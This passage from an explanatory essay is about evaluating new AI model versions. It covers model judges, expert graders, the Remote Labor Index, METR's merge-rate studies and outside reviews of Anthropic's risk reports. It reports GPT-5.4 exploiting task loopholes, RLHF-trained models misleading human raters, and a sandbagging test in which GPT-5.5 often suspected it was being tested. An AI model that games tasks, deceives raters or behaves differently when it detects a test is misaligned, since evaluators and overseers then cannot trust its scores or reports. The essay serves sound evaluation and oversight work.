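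Arnal and colleagues then had DeepSeek V4-Pro fill in the same forms. Its rankings matched those of an individual expert better (0.47) than two experts matched each other, and its average scores put the six models in the same order as the experts' did.

| | Quality score, experts | Quality score, AI judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
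| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge exaggerated the differences between models. It nearly doubled the quality gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, from 0.36 to 0.68 points, and nearly tripled the checklist gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. A developer who used it to compare two versions could easily mistake a small change for a large one.

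Each expert's ranking probably combines a common standard with personal quirks. Two experts differ because both have quirks, whereas the judge's scoring is more consistent, which would explain why it correlates more highly with individual experts than they do with each other. That would make the judge useful for estimating the average expert's ranking, but it would still miss a regression that only some experts could see. Arnal and colleagues argue that the higher correlation is only a by-product of the judge's more spread-out scores, but this isn't convincing because τ depends on the order of the answers, not the distance between them. The study also tested only one judge, on models whose quality varied widely.

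### Work judged as a whole

Some automatic scores fail because they check only parts of a job when the customer needs the whole job done. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis that professionals had already completed for pay. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three human graders then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

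The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the newer figure is about 6 points, so the rise is clear, but the index could miss a 5-point fall in the next version. Agreement between graders is also more informative now than in 2025, when graders rejected nearly all the work and so had few chances to disagree.

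METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. In an August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on about 40% of 18 tasks from open-source projects, but none of its code was ready to add to the projects without changes. The problems included missing documentation, inadequate test coverage and poor code quality.

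METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the test set Li used for coding judges, reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, so METR used 68%, not 100%, as the baseline for the AI patches.

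The study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would. But the gap matters for regression testing even if it is smaller now. Suppose an old and a new version both pass the tests on 75% of issues, but a maintainer would merge 50% of the old version's passing patches and only 40% of the new version's. The test score stays at 75%, while the share of issues with a patch the maintainer would merge falls from 37.5% to 30%.

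People who read a model's work can also find that a task scored as a success should not count as one. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long a person would need. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the automatic scores for GPT-5.4 implied a horizon of about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Reviewing only the new version's successes this closely would bias the comparison against it, so the same reviewers should read both versions' work.

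### Comparing two versions by hand

Most teams can't commission a study of this size, but they can make their own hands-on testing more systematic. The housing association, for example, could take real conversations that it hasn't used in earlier tests, generate a reply from each version, remove the labels and shuffle the order. OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, tools, scoring and budget the same when claiming that one system beats another. Here that includes the system prompt and the effort setting, which caused confusion in Claude Code.

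Raters need written criteria before they see any replies. If they are asked only "Which is better?", one may reward brevity and another warmth. For replies to a tenant, "Would you send this under your own name?" is a narrower question, and a short list of reasons for saying no makes the answers comparable. Each rater should score alone first, as in TASTE, so that there is a record of what they thought before hearing from a confident colleague.

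Some faults, such as flattery, forgetfulness and a steadily colder tone, may take ten turns to appear. Raters should therefore also hold some long conversations with each version, again without knowing which is which, and write down anything odd. These notes can't reliably show how often a fault occurs, but they can reveal faults that nobody had written a criterion for.

The number of conversations matters as much as the number of raters. If people prefer the old version's reply in 60% of all conversations, a comparison needs a sample of about 190 to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. With 30 conversations, the chance is about one in five. Having five raters judge the same 30 conversations would reduce the effect of individual taste, but the sample would still cover only 30 situations.

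The team also has to decide in advance when a concern will block a release. Suppose five people independently test each version. Each has a 10% chance of raising a serious concern about a sound release and a 50% chance of noticing a real fault.

| Rule | Sound releases blocked | Faulty releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five raises a concern | 41% | 97% |
| At least two of five raise a concern | 8% | 81% |

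If a delay does little harm, the stricter rule may be justified despite its false alarms. If the team releases every month, blocking two sound releases in five will soon lead people to ignore the rule. As a compromise, a single concern could pause the release until someone has examined the conversation, and two independent reports of the same problem could block it until the developer has fixed the problem. A serious incident, such as giving away the key-safe code, should block the release even if only one rater saw it. Without such a rule, the team has to weigh testers' doubts against good scores on the day of the decision, as happened before the GPT-4o update.

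### The price of human judgement, and its mistakes

The EuroExec experts took about 50 minutes per answer. At that pace, two experts would need a combined 500 hours to each grade two versions' answers to 150 questions. Arnal and colleagues found 150 questions more than enough to rank their six models, but successive versions of one model usually differ less, so ranking them would take more questions.

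Paying for human raters doesn't guarantee correct labels either. The maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the patches their own projects had merged. In the experiment with deliberately impaired service agents, people gave good satisfaction scores to a polite assistant that never finished a task.

Human error, like a model judge's, can also change with the version being graded. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text was correct. After the training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the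 reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Both increases are larger than the 15 points that turned the housing association's 5-point loss into an apparent gain when a model was the judge.

The experiment used older models, and its raters were rushed and lacked the resources of a professional reviewer. Raters would probably do better with more time and with access to what the agent did as well as what it wrote. A team can also measure the problem by including some of the new version's answers that it has already verified by running the code or checking the records. If raters pass more bad answers from the new version than from the old one, their preferences need the same correction as a model judge's scores, and a paired audit that relies on their labels will contain the same errors.

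### Asking outsiders about the overall risk

No test measures the overall risk that a misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators does not specify how they should assess misalignment. Developers therefore combine many kinds of evidence into a written argument and ask outsiders to criticise it.

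Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from narrower problems. The report argues partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models, which it says makes such severe misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This has the same weakness as reusing a judge's old error rates, since the new model may differ in the respect that matters. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

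In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. They read the internal version of the report but had no further access to Anthropic's data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept its conclusions.

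METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' alignment. The verdict is therefore a poor guide to the next version, because a more capable model could behave just as well in every test and still be more dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A method that would answer "low" whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence, and would score 0 on the Youden index used for judges. METR did not say the report's methods were that uninformative, but it doubted their ability to distinguish low risk from higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker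 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large staff and all had given the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

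### What evaluators may see and publish

METR's access has varied between reviews. For a pilot risk report in 2025, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, more than it had for the misalignment review in October 2026. By then it was already investigating, in much greater depth, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

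The greater access led the reviewers to a more specific conclusion in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public can check much less of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Unlike the October review, whose whole argument was public, the November one requires readers to trust METR's reading of documents they can't see.

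Anthropic announced standing access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
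| Publication | METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Each organisation publishes independently |
| Developer's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

These terms are better than those of the October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

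Access to a model's reasoning can change how an evaluator interprets a good result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But OpenAI had let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

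Reviewers need more than access to compare two model versions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If reviewers read different documents for the old and new versions, they can rate the risk of both as "low" even though one is riskier. Evaluators who stay inside a company across releases could repeat the same interviews, read transcripts from the same situations and report what had changed.
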